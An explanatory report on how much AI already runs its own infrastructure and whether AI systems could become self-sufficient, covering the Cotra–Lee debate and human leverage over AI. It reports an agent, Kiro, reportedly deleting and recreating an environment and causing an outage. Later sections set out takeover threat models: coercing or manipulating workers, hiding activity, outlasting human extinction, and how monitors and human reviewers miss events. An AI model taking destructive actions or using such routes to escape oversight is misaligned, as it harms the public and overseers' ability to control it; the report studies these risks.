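AlphaChip, an older Google program, arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as memory arrays. It places them on a grid one at a time, and ordinary software then fits the smaller parts around them. AlphaChip learns from a score based on the length of the wires and how crowded the parts and wiring are. In 2021, its creators claimed in *Nature* that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers.

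*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew each time. The TPU team decided whether to use each layout, and took a long time to trust AlphaChip even after it was beating people on the usual measures.

Other researchers have disputed the results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested AlphaChip on public designs and found that older methods did better. Goldie and her co-authors objected that the tests left out AlphaChip's training on earlier chips, gave it too little computing power, stopped its training too soon and used outdated chip technology.

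A revised, peer-reviewed version of the assessment addressed most of these points. It used the pre-trained model that Google had released, nearly ten times as many data-collecting jobs as before, twice the recommended amount of training and designs in more modern technology. Human engineers and simulated annealing still did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse, also needed far less computing power. AlphaChip's score was only weakly related to the quality of the finished layout.

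*Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it in 2024, with an addendum. But Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. Both sides have commercial interests. Igor Markov, one of the critics, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and the AlphaChip team has founded Ricursive, a chip design company valued at $4 billion.

AlphaChip is probably useful for designing Google's most important chips, because Google had little reason to put poor layouts into them. The evidence that it beats good conventional software is much weaker. But that dispute matters less for how much Google depends on AI than it does for science, because Google could go back to another program or to its engineers for this step.

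### Agents that run the design tools

Newer agents run the design software themselves, writing a circuit description, launching a simulation, reading the errors and trying again. The three companies that dominate chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell such agents and measure autonomy on their own scales. In Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, a Cadence executive places most of the company's agents at an advanced Level 4 and one demonstration at Level 5, the top of its scale, but only "in one domain". Synopsys (2026) advertises "fully autonomous" agents that it developed with Nvidia, but also insists that human engineers must always be in the loop.

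Synopsys planned to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Older programs that follow fixed rules still check what the agents propose. This makes it safer to let the agents work unattended for hours, because a faulty circuit should fail a check before it reaches an engineer.

The reported gains come from the companies that sell or use the tools. Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design* relays a claim that agents at Nvidia will test circuit code more than 40 times faster. The Chinese company Empyrean says its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one. The companies measure different tasks from different starting points, so their figures can't be compared.

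Some startups claim to have automated the whole design. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, on the Russian site iXBT, describes Redwood, an AI accelerator from Architect Labs. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that engineers wrote only a high-level specification, and that the company's system then designed the circuit, tested it and wrote its software in under two weeks. Redwood exists only on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture:

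| Running the same small language model | Tokens a second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood on an FPGA, measured | 12.1 | n/a |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood as a finished chip, forecast | 49 | 1.335 W |

Redwood is forecast to be 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's chip and 3.4 times as efficient, but so far it is slower. Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood and used it to find improvements to Redwood's software, which the company called an early form of recursive self-improvement. This is a real but very narrow example of AI improving the hardware it runs on.

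Another startup's processor, Frostbite, is at a similar stage. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that in tests before manufacture, it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple type of processor. The figure was 3.83 times on 15 workloads that AI had not tuned.

Larger companies have also shortened chip design. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a newsletter article on a Chinese business site, OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip ready for manufacture, compared with the usual 18 to 24 months. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the speedup, because Broadcom also brought years of experience and existing designs.

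Agents also design analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound and are traditionally the work of specialists. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents write programs that draw the circuit, then check and revise it tens or hundreds of times. People supply the specification, decide what counts as good enough and review the results at set points. The agents used an openly available design kit for an old manufacturing process, so the work is only weak evidence of what they can do with the most advanced chips.

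People still make the most important decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that human engineers define what a chip does and how it works, and it answers "Probably not" to whether machines can now design machines. The July 2026 review *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* found that circuit code written directly by language models often doesn't work as intended. Fixing an error in a finished chip may mean manufacturing it again, so companies have a strong reason to keep a person responsible for the final design.

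### Cooling and electricity

AI has directly controlled some cooling equipment for years. In 2016, DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data center by up to 40%. Its system recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. Operators found this laborious, and in 2018 Google let a newer system adjust the equipment itself.

Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings with uncertain predictions and those that broke safety limits, then sent its choice to the building's local control system, which checked the instructions again before following them. Operators could take back control at any time, and ordinary automatic rules took over if the AI failed. Energy savings averaged 30% after several months.

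Google stopped approving each of the AI's cooling changes because the approvals took more effort than they were worth. Instead, it set limits on the AI, as Ant does with its fraud model. This suits cooling because temperatures change slowly enough for people to notice a problem and the older rules still work.

Meta reported in 2024 that, in a trial, a similar approach had cut the energy used by its cooling fans by 20% and its water use by 4%. The energy savings are a small part of a site's total electricity use. If a large data center used 100 MW for computing and another 20 MW for cooling and other overheads, even a 30% cut in overheads would save only 6 MW, or 5% of the total.

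On the power grid, AI mostly advises. Grid operators must find the cheapest way to run power stations without overloading any line or letting voltages stray too far, a calculation called optimal power flow. Google trained a neural network to estimate the answer quickly, and AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of the network's answers that stayed within all the limits from 14% to over 88%. Other software would still need to correct the rest. This is a research result, and the network doesn't run any power stations.

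PJM announced in 2025 that it would use AI tools from Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, to help process applications from new power plants. People have time to check this planning work. The grid's fastest responses come from much simpler devices that act without human input but don't use AI, such as the automatic switches on the Virginia line that failed in 2024.

### Finding and fixing faults

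Diagnosing a fault is easier to hand over to AI than repairing it, because a wrong diagnosis does no harm until somebody acts on it. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

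Cloud companies sell agents for the same purpose. Amazon's DevOps Agent investigates a fault and proposes a repair, which engineers then carry out. Amazon estimates that the agent found the cause more than 86% of the time when its own teams used it. Customers can let Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent make changes on its own or require it to get approval first.

An AI agent acting alone may already have caused an outage. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AWS service went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

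Amazon disputed the report's emphasis. It blamed a person who had given the agent wider access than intended, and argued that any other tool, or someone typing commands by hand, could have caused the same problem. Only one service had failed in one region, a tool that shows customers their costs. By default, Kiro asks for permission before it acts.

The two accounts are compatible. An agent made a destructive choice, and carelessly set permissions let it take effect. The damage an agent can do depends on the access it has at the time, which may be wider than its maker's default. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review changes to live systems, so the agent again needed approval to make them.

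### Work that needs hands

Robots do very little of the repair work inside data centers, where technicians still do most of the work on servers, pipes and power equipment. Robots have fetched tapes in storage libraries for decades, and Microsoft researchers have described machines that could clean and reconnect optical cables.

Repairs needn't take many hours. At the lower of the failure rates given earlier, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs has about 14 failures a day, which would take seven hours of labour if each needed half an hour of physical work. The work is difficult for a robot because it is varied, ranging from sliding out a circuit board to finding a leak behind a wall.

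Chip factories are more automated. In the largest ones, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers from machine to machine, and software decides where each wafer goes next. Most of this technology is conventional, and much of it is older than today's AI. Despite this automation, TSMC employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024, including the engineers who adjust and repair the machines. AI has begun to help with the calculations behind manufacturing. For example, AlphaEvolve made chip-printing simulations several times faster at a company called Substrate, but engineers still have to test whether the results hold up in a factory.

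### The layers compared

The table runs from the most automated layer to the least. It describes leading companies, and most others are further behind.

| Layer | Degree of automation | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Acts alone, within limits | Adjusts equipment every few minutes | Set the limits, take over when needed |
| Assigning jobs to machines | AI-designed formula acts alone | Found the formula | Set the goal, tested and introduced the formula |
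| Software | Acts under approval | Writes most new code and checks some of it | Choose goals, review changes |
| Research on AI | Acts under approval | Runs and designs experiments | Choose problems, judge results |
| Fault repair | Advises, sometimes acts | Finds causes, proposes fixes | Grant access, approve or make repairs |
| Chip design | Advises or acts under approval | Writes, tests and arranges circuits | Decide what to build, approve the final design |
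| Power grid | Advises | Estimates power flows, helps with planning | Run the grid with conventional software |
| Chip manufacture | Mostly conventional automation | Speeds up some simulations | Adjust and repair the machines |
| Data center repairs | Almost none | Identifies some faulty parts | Replace parts, fix pipes and wiring |

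## Could AI keep itself running without people?

AI still does very little of the physical work that keeps its own machines running. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

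Cotra wanted a milestone that left less room for argument than "artificial general intelligence", which some commentators think has already arrived. Her definition covers the work AI systems are doing as well as the work they could do. A model that knows how to run a power station doesn't count if people still run all the power stations, because it might have no robots in place when the people were gone. Cotra considers this a strength. She expects AI companies and chip makers to hand over the work as soon as AI can do it.

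### The work people would leave behind

Electricity would be the most urgent problem, since power stations need fuel and repairs. Robots would also have to look after the buildings and replace failed parts.

The AI population could first grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers with lithography machines, and construct new buildings and power plants. In the long run, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science far beyond what people know today.

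Surviving would be much easier than growing. Suppose 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 ran on 32 H100s each, and each chip lasted six years. In a century they would use up

1,000 × 32 × 100 ÷ 6 ≈ 530,000 chips

That is under 3% of the about 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. The calculation assumes that spare chips would still work after decades in storage, which is doubtful. But a small population of AI systems could probably run for a long time without a chip factory. It would need electricity the whole time, about 36 MW for the 1,000 copies.

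### Two forecasts

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, which the magazine Asterisk published in June 2026. He put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at under 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

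Lee bases much of this on robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why but suspects reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving cars took a similar course. Ten years ago their software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

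Cotra expects companies to automate physical work while AI becomes much more intelligent. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the use of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once it can do the work. Lunch delivery may be a poor guide to that industry, which has far more money and a much stronger reason to automate. But Starship's delivery robots show that a robot can work as intended and still spread slowly.

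### Hands and repairs

Lee's first technical objection concerns hands. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. According to the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further and argues that engineers lack the sensors even to record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar and radar do for self-driving cars.

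Cotra suspects that the robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would quickly make the existing robots useful. Devices controlled by people provide some evidence for her view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, cites a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane inside. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) points out that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch.

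These examples are good evidence that a well-controlled machine can do skilled work, but much weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply for years. Lee's second objection is about this cost and durability. He contrasts a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars and needs repairs after a few days with a human body that can work for decades.

Tesla's experience with its Optimus robot gives some support to both sides. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk named the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. Musk agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was the main difficulty in the design. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. A month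 earlier, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* had reported that Tesla was making about ten times as many robots as before but still struggled to make them reliably.

Durability affects both the cost of robots and the number in use. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it wore out after a month, it would never pay for itself. The number of working robots, once production has been steady for long enough, is

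working robots = robots made per year × years each one lasts

Tesla designed its Optimus line to make a million robots a year. At that rate, only about 83,000 would be working at any time if each lasted a month, but 5 million would be if each lasted five years. Making robots last longer can therefore increase the number in use as much as building more factories.

Lee concedes that hands may matter less if robots become cheap and reliable. People could redesign machines with bigger knobs, for instance, so that clumsy robots could do most of the work.

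### How fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Output has kept growing quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the same half and expected about 60,000 for the year (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). In the third quarter, companies shipped over 16,000, about as many as in all of 2025.

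Most of the third-quarter growth in humanoid robot shipments came from robots serving the public in places such as theme parks and shops. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), robots in factories and warehouses were still mostly in trials to show whether they could do the work. Robots that greet visitors are still far from being able to repair a cooling pipe.

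Extending the trend to 2031 gives 75 million humanoid robots, but Denain and Rivière distrust the projection because most current buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global expects only half a million by 2030.

Their more useful estimate starts by supposing that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is suddenly enormous. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although American companies could convert car plants in less than a year. The scarcest parts would be reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for strength at each joint. The world makes about 3 million of one type, the planetary reducer, each year, and a simple humanoid needs six:

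3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is the limit today if every planetary reducer goes into a humanoid. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. They think making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

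*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if robots did the building instead of people. Automated industry could extract materials, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and make chips to train the AI that controls the robots. Each round of growth would add to the capacity for the next, which Forethought calls an industrial explosion.

Binder estimates that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its output roughly every year with 2017 methods if it put everything it made into further growth. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the economy reinvested half as much, output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower in the early years because the first robots and machine tools would be scarce. Electricity generation, for example, would take about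 four years to double.

All of this depends on AI that can do any cognitive job a person can, which Binder says does not exist yet. He is mostly right that leaving a few jobs to people wouldn't stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. But even a machine economy 20 times the size of today's would stop without those workers.

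### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a certain fault in a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn it, just as most people would.

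Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this know-how, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace factory workers with robots. A factory would save their salaries, but it might not run much faster, and he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps open factories faster is valuable. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable but wonders whether unwritten expertise is the main obstacle to building them, in which case robots wouldn't help much.

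In his thought experiment, the experts vanish before anyone has recorded what they know, whereas Cotra expects AI systems to work beside them for years. The disagreement is then about how much an AI can learn from the experts while they are still there. Automation in chip factories over the next few years would provide some evidence.

### Jobs scattered around the world

The difficult work in a chip factory is at least concentrated in one place, but Lee also points to work spread across many places, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. He expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised machines with a person who carries parts and fixes faults, because a humanoid that can do everything costs more.

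Automating each of these jobs separately may not be very profitable, as Collier noted. But Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of them together, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time.

Lee's test is humanoid robots. If robots in general improve quickly but companies make few humanoids, he would conclude that people will remain essential. If cheap, reliable humanoids multiply, even mediocre ones, he would see that as evidence that he was wrong. The rise in shipments in 2026 fits the second case better, but robots that wear out after a month would not count as reliable.

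### Routes without robots

An AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a very capable AI could direct people and machines in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Over time, AI systems might run inside something like bacteria, which reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She doesn't think anyone can put a very low probability on this.

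Lee is more doubtful about the timing. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Matching the body's ability to repair itself may likewise require a kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way eventually. No production figures or price trends exist for this route, so the forecasts depend almost entirely on how quickly each of them expects superhuman AI to make discoveries.

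### A few people with earpieces

Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone, in which AI systems rely on people only for simple physical work. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do, so they wouldn't need any expertise themselves. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if people were willing to live like that, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

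Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work and thousands of people the rest. Lee thinks the scattered jobs would add up to far more people, probably tens of millions, though he is unsure of the number. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, but nobody seems to have counted them. She wants someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes, because a small group might be coerced into helping an AI take over, or do so willingly.

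It also matters how easily the AI could replace those people. If it needed a few thousand workers to carry boxes, it could choose from billions, and no single worker could demand much. In Emerson's theory, the workers would have to join together to gain power, as organised labour does. But if it needed the few engineers who understand a particular lithography machine, each of them could cause it serious trouble.

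### Would killing everyone be suicide?

AI Impacts argued that an AI can't wreck the power grid without wrecking itself. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who had claimed that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second.

The argument relies partly on people noticing if an AI practised the work it would have to take over. But people might ask it to practise, for example by having it design self-copying machines, which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request. The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. Some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI might do the same.

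An AI with long-term aims would have a strong reason to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, and Cotra agrees. The chips it already had could last for years, so it would most urgently need robots that could keep the power on.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar requirement by considering human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that his team studied whether an AI could cause it through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and concluded that this would be extremely hard but not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would have to keep acting without human support after society had begun to collapse. That is less than Cotra's definition requires, since the AI would only have to last until it had killed everyone.

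Vermeer lists three other requirements. The AI would need to aim for human extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, and be able to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help. It would need people's help at first, even if it could later do without them.

### Control before independence

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack, perhaps in secret. She therefore warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to put safety measures in place.

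The If Anyone Builds It page *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* describes how a superintelligence could run on computers that people had built, take control of their industrial machines, and use existing robots to build better robot factories until it no longer needed people. The page presents this as a guess. It doesn't explain the hardest step, which is how the AI would take control of the machines or keep the people who run them cooperating. But an AI that starts with a working industrial economy has much less to do than one that has to build everything itself.

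Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped make governments answer to them. Rulers with oil wealth can more easily ignore their people. An AI that needed millions of willing workers would have to keep them alive and supplied, and they could bargain if they acted together. This would give them some protection, but they might still be unable to remove the AI from control.

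## How does the balance shift as AI takes over more of the work?

People would keep some leverage over an AI even if it needed only a few of them. How much would depend less on their share of the work than on whether anyone else could do it and whether society could tolerate the AI stopping.

### One missing task can stop everything

Most production needs several kinds of work, and extra work of one kind doesn't make up for the absence of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of economic growth on this idea. They use a number, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily one task can stand in for another. If it is one-half, their formula for an economy with 100 equally important tasks becomes

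output = 1 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀₀)

where y₁ is the amount of the first task, y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. When every amount is 100, output is 1. Suppose machines take over 99 of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while people go on doing the last one as before. Output rises to 100 and no further. If those people stop work, output falls to zero, just as it would have if everyone had stopped work before the machines arrived. The people who do the last 1% of the work can therefore stop as much as the people who once did all of it.

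Not every such veto works quickly, though, since data centers need electricity all the time but can go without new chips for years.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human oversight will be the last 1% of the work and will limit growth even if AI does the other 99%. A firm can't run without electricity, but it can keep producing without oversight, at least until something goes wrong. Oversight therefore gives people a veto only if owners or laws require it.

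By the same formula, output also falls to zero if AI fails at an essential task that nobody else can still do. Society can therefore become dependent on AI as soon as it loses the ability to do one essential task for itself, whereas AI becomes independent only when it has taken over all of them. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks from its misuse, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

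### Why a smaller workforce has less hold

Suppose a country needs 10,000 technicians to keep its AI systems running, and 50,000 people have the skills. The systems stop only if fewer than 10,000 of those people are willing to work, so the number who must refuse is

50,000 − 10,000 + 1 = 40,001

or 80% of them. If better tools cut the number of jobs to 100, then 49,901 people must refuse, or 99.8%. The 100 people on duty could meet in one room and agree to strike, but they would achieve little with 49,900 others able to replace them.

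Technicians' loyalty also becomes cheaper to buy as their numbers fall. Paying each one an extra $1,000 a day costs $10 million a day with 10,000 technicians and $100,000 with 100. Secrets become easier to keep too. If each person independently has a 1% chance of raising the alarm about something dangerous, somebody in a workforce of 10,000 almost certainly will. The chance that anyone does falls to 63% with 100 people and 10% with ten.

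| Jobs | People with the skills | Share who must refuse | Cost of $1,000 a day extra for each worker | Chance that somebody raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 80% | $10 million | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 99.8% | $100,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 120 | 17.5% | $100,000 | 63% |

The last row is an exception. Few people will train for a job that employs only 100, so the number of people with the skills may shrink too. If it falls to 120, 21 people can stop the whole system. Specialists in a particular lithography machine may be in this position, unless an AI could direct untrained people to do their work.

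Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that when machines take over some tasks, the tasks that still need people become more valuable and workers' incomes can rise, so the remaining workers may not be cheap. This weakens the argument about money less than it seems to, because an operator that went from 10,000 technicians to 100 could pay each of them 100 times as much without spending more in total.

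### When AI runs the off switch

People can lose their hold in another way, without any change in the number of workers. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene:

- whether they can locate the activity
- whether they can see what it is doing
- whether somebody has effective authority to stop it
- whether they can isolate the parts involved
- how much important work depends on it
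- whether an independent fallback exists

Automation can weaken most of the practical means of controlling an AI without changing anyone's formal authority over it. Suppose a company lets AI keep the list of its running systems, issue passwords and repair its network. The chief executive can still order everything shut down, but the staff would need the AI's list and passwords to carry out the order.

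Monitoring has a similar problem. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous events, and a person reading the raw records misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can raise the alarm, only 2% of events go unnoticed. Now suppose the person sees only the monitor's reports and must confirm each one before anything happens. The monitor misses 10% of events, the person wrongly dismisses 20% of the events it reports, and 28% get through. If the person gets tired and dismisses half, 55% get through. But reading the raw records may not be realistic when agents produce as many as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

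*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. It draws on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about the situation when they suddenly have to take over. People who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention. Even experienced programmers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. The paper adds that poor oversight could feed into the training of later systems.

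That paper is a position paper, and its evidence mostly concerns individuals using AI tools rather than the crews who run data centers. Automation does not necessarily have this effect. Google's cooling operators, for example, could still take back control after they stopped approving every change.

### Two curves that need not meet

Society's dependence on AI and AI's dependence on people can change at different speeds. Suppose shutting down a country's AI systems as a precaution would cost $50 billion today, and that cost doubles every year. The government would pay up to $500 billion to avoid the danger. The AI systems need 10 million workers today, and that number halves every two years.

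After four years, a shutdown costs $800 billion, so the government won't order one, although the AI systems still need 2.5 million workers. At that rate, it takes about 47 years for the number of workers needed to fall below one. For more than four decades, people could stop the AI by refusing to work, but the government would consider a shutdown too expensive. It would change its mind only if the danger looked much worse or somebody made a shutdown cheaper.

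The figures are invented, and real trends would bend. At least four paths seem possible:

- **Dependence comes first.** Society can't afford to disconnect the AI, and some time later the AI stops needing people. The example above follows this path.
- **Both sides stay dependent.** Some essential task never passes to machines, so each side can always hurt the other.
- **Independence comes first.** The AI can maintain itself while society could still manage without it. People could afford to disconnect it, but refusing to work would no longer be enough, and they would have to cut it off physically.
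- **Society's dependence falls.** People keep other ways to do the work, or build new ones, and a shutdown gets cheaper.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a condition under which the second path holds. If the world's computing power has a ceiling, and replacing everyone who does an essential physical task would take more than that, people will go on doing at least part of the task. For example, if replacing one worker took the computing power of one H100, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 couldn't replace 30 million workers. The ceiling is the argument's weak point, because computing power has been growing quickly and robots may come to need less of it.

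Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest that the last tasks could take a long time to automate. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding back output. Their draft is preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over in the past. They also model the whole economy, while keeping AI's own infrastructure running involves fewer tasks. AI could therefore become self-sufficient much earlier, as Cotra expects.

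### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever made a threat or resisted a shutdown. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can work without them. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. Even dictators rely on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

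In the paper's account, AI removes these needs one at a time. Unions lose leverage when employers can use AI instead of workers. Governments that rely on taxes from AI companies come to resemble the oil-rich states in Binder's comparison. Machines replace the police and soldiers who might have refused orders. Competition drives the change, as in MIRI's example of the two investment firms, so it continues even if nobody wants the result.

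Kulveit et al. also explain why one institution may not be able to make up for another's failure. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

Labour's share of income has been stable, so it does not yet show the main trend the argument predicts. Oil wealth is also an imperfect comparison, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. The argument is still useful for judging who controls the off switch, because a few owners and officials might keep control of the infrastructure while everyone else loses the means to influence how they use it.

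Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society heading for disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted and redirected new technologies. The November 2026 votes to restrict data centers fit this objection. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

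Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations could increase or reduce dependence on AI. A firm that expects another suspension like the one in June 2026 has a reason to keep its older systems. A firm that expects AI to be permanent may dismiss the staff who can work without it, and students may not bother to learn those workers' skills. Jedlička warns of major social conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives.

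Three other replies focus on whether the AI itself could gain the upper hand.

Owners keep legal control, because an AI has no legal right to its servers and its owners can order it off them. But property doesn't guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the aristocrats lost out to other people rather than to machines, the example doesn't show that AI would gain power from its owners.

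Competition makes customers less dependent on any one model. Fable 5's users, for example, switched to another model within a day. But competition may also make customers more dependent on AI as a whole, because it rewards firms that hand over more work to AI. Rival models are also little help if everyone needs to switch at once.

**AI isn't one agent and can't bargain as one.** Thousands of copies working for different companies have no common demand to make, which is a convincing reason to doubt that today's AI systems could jointly hold society to ransom. That reason could weaken, because hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in coordinated, though they were all taking part in one company's test. It also doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on AI systems bargaining.

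### Is delegation still reversible?

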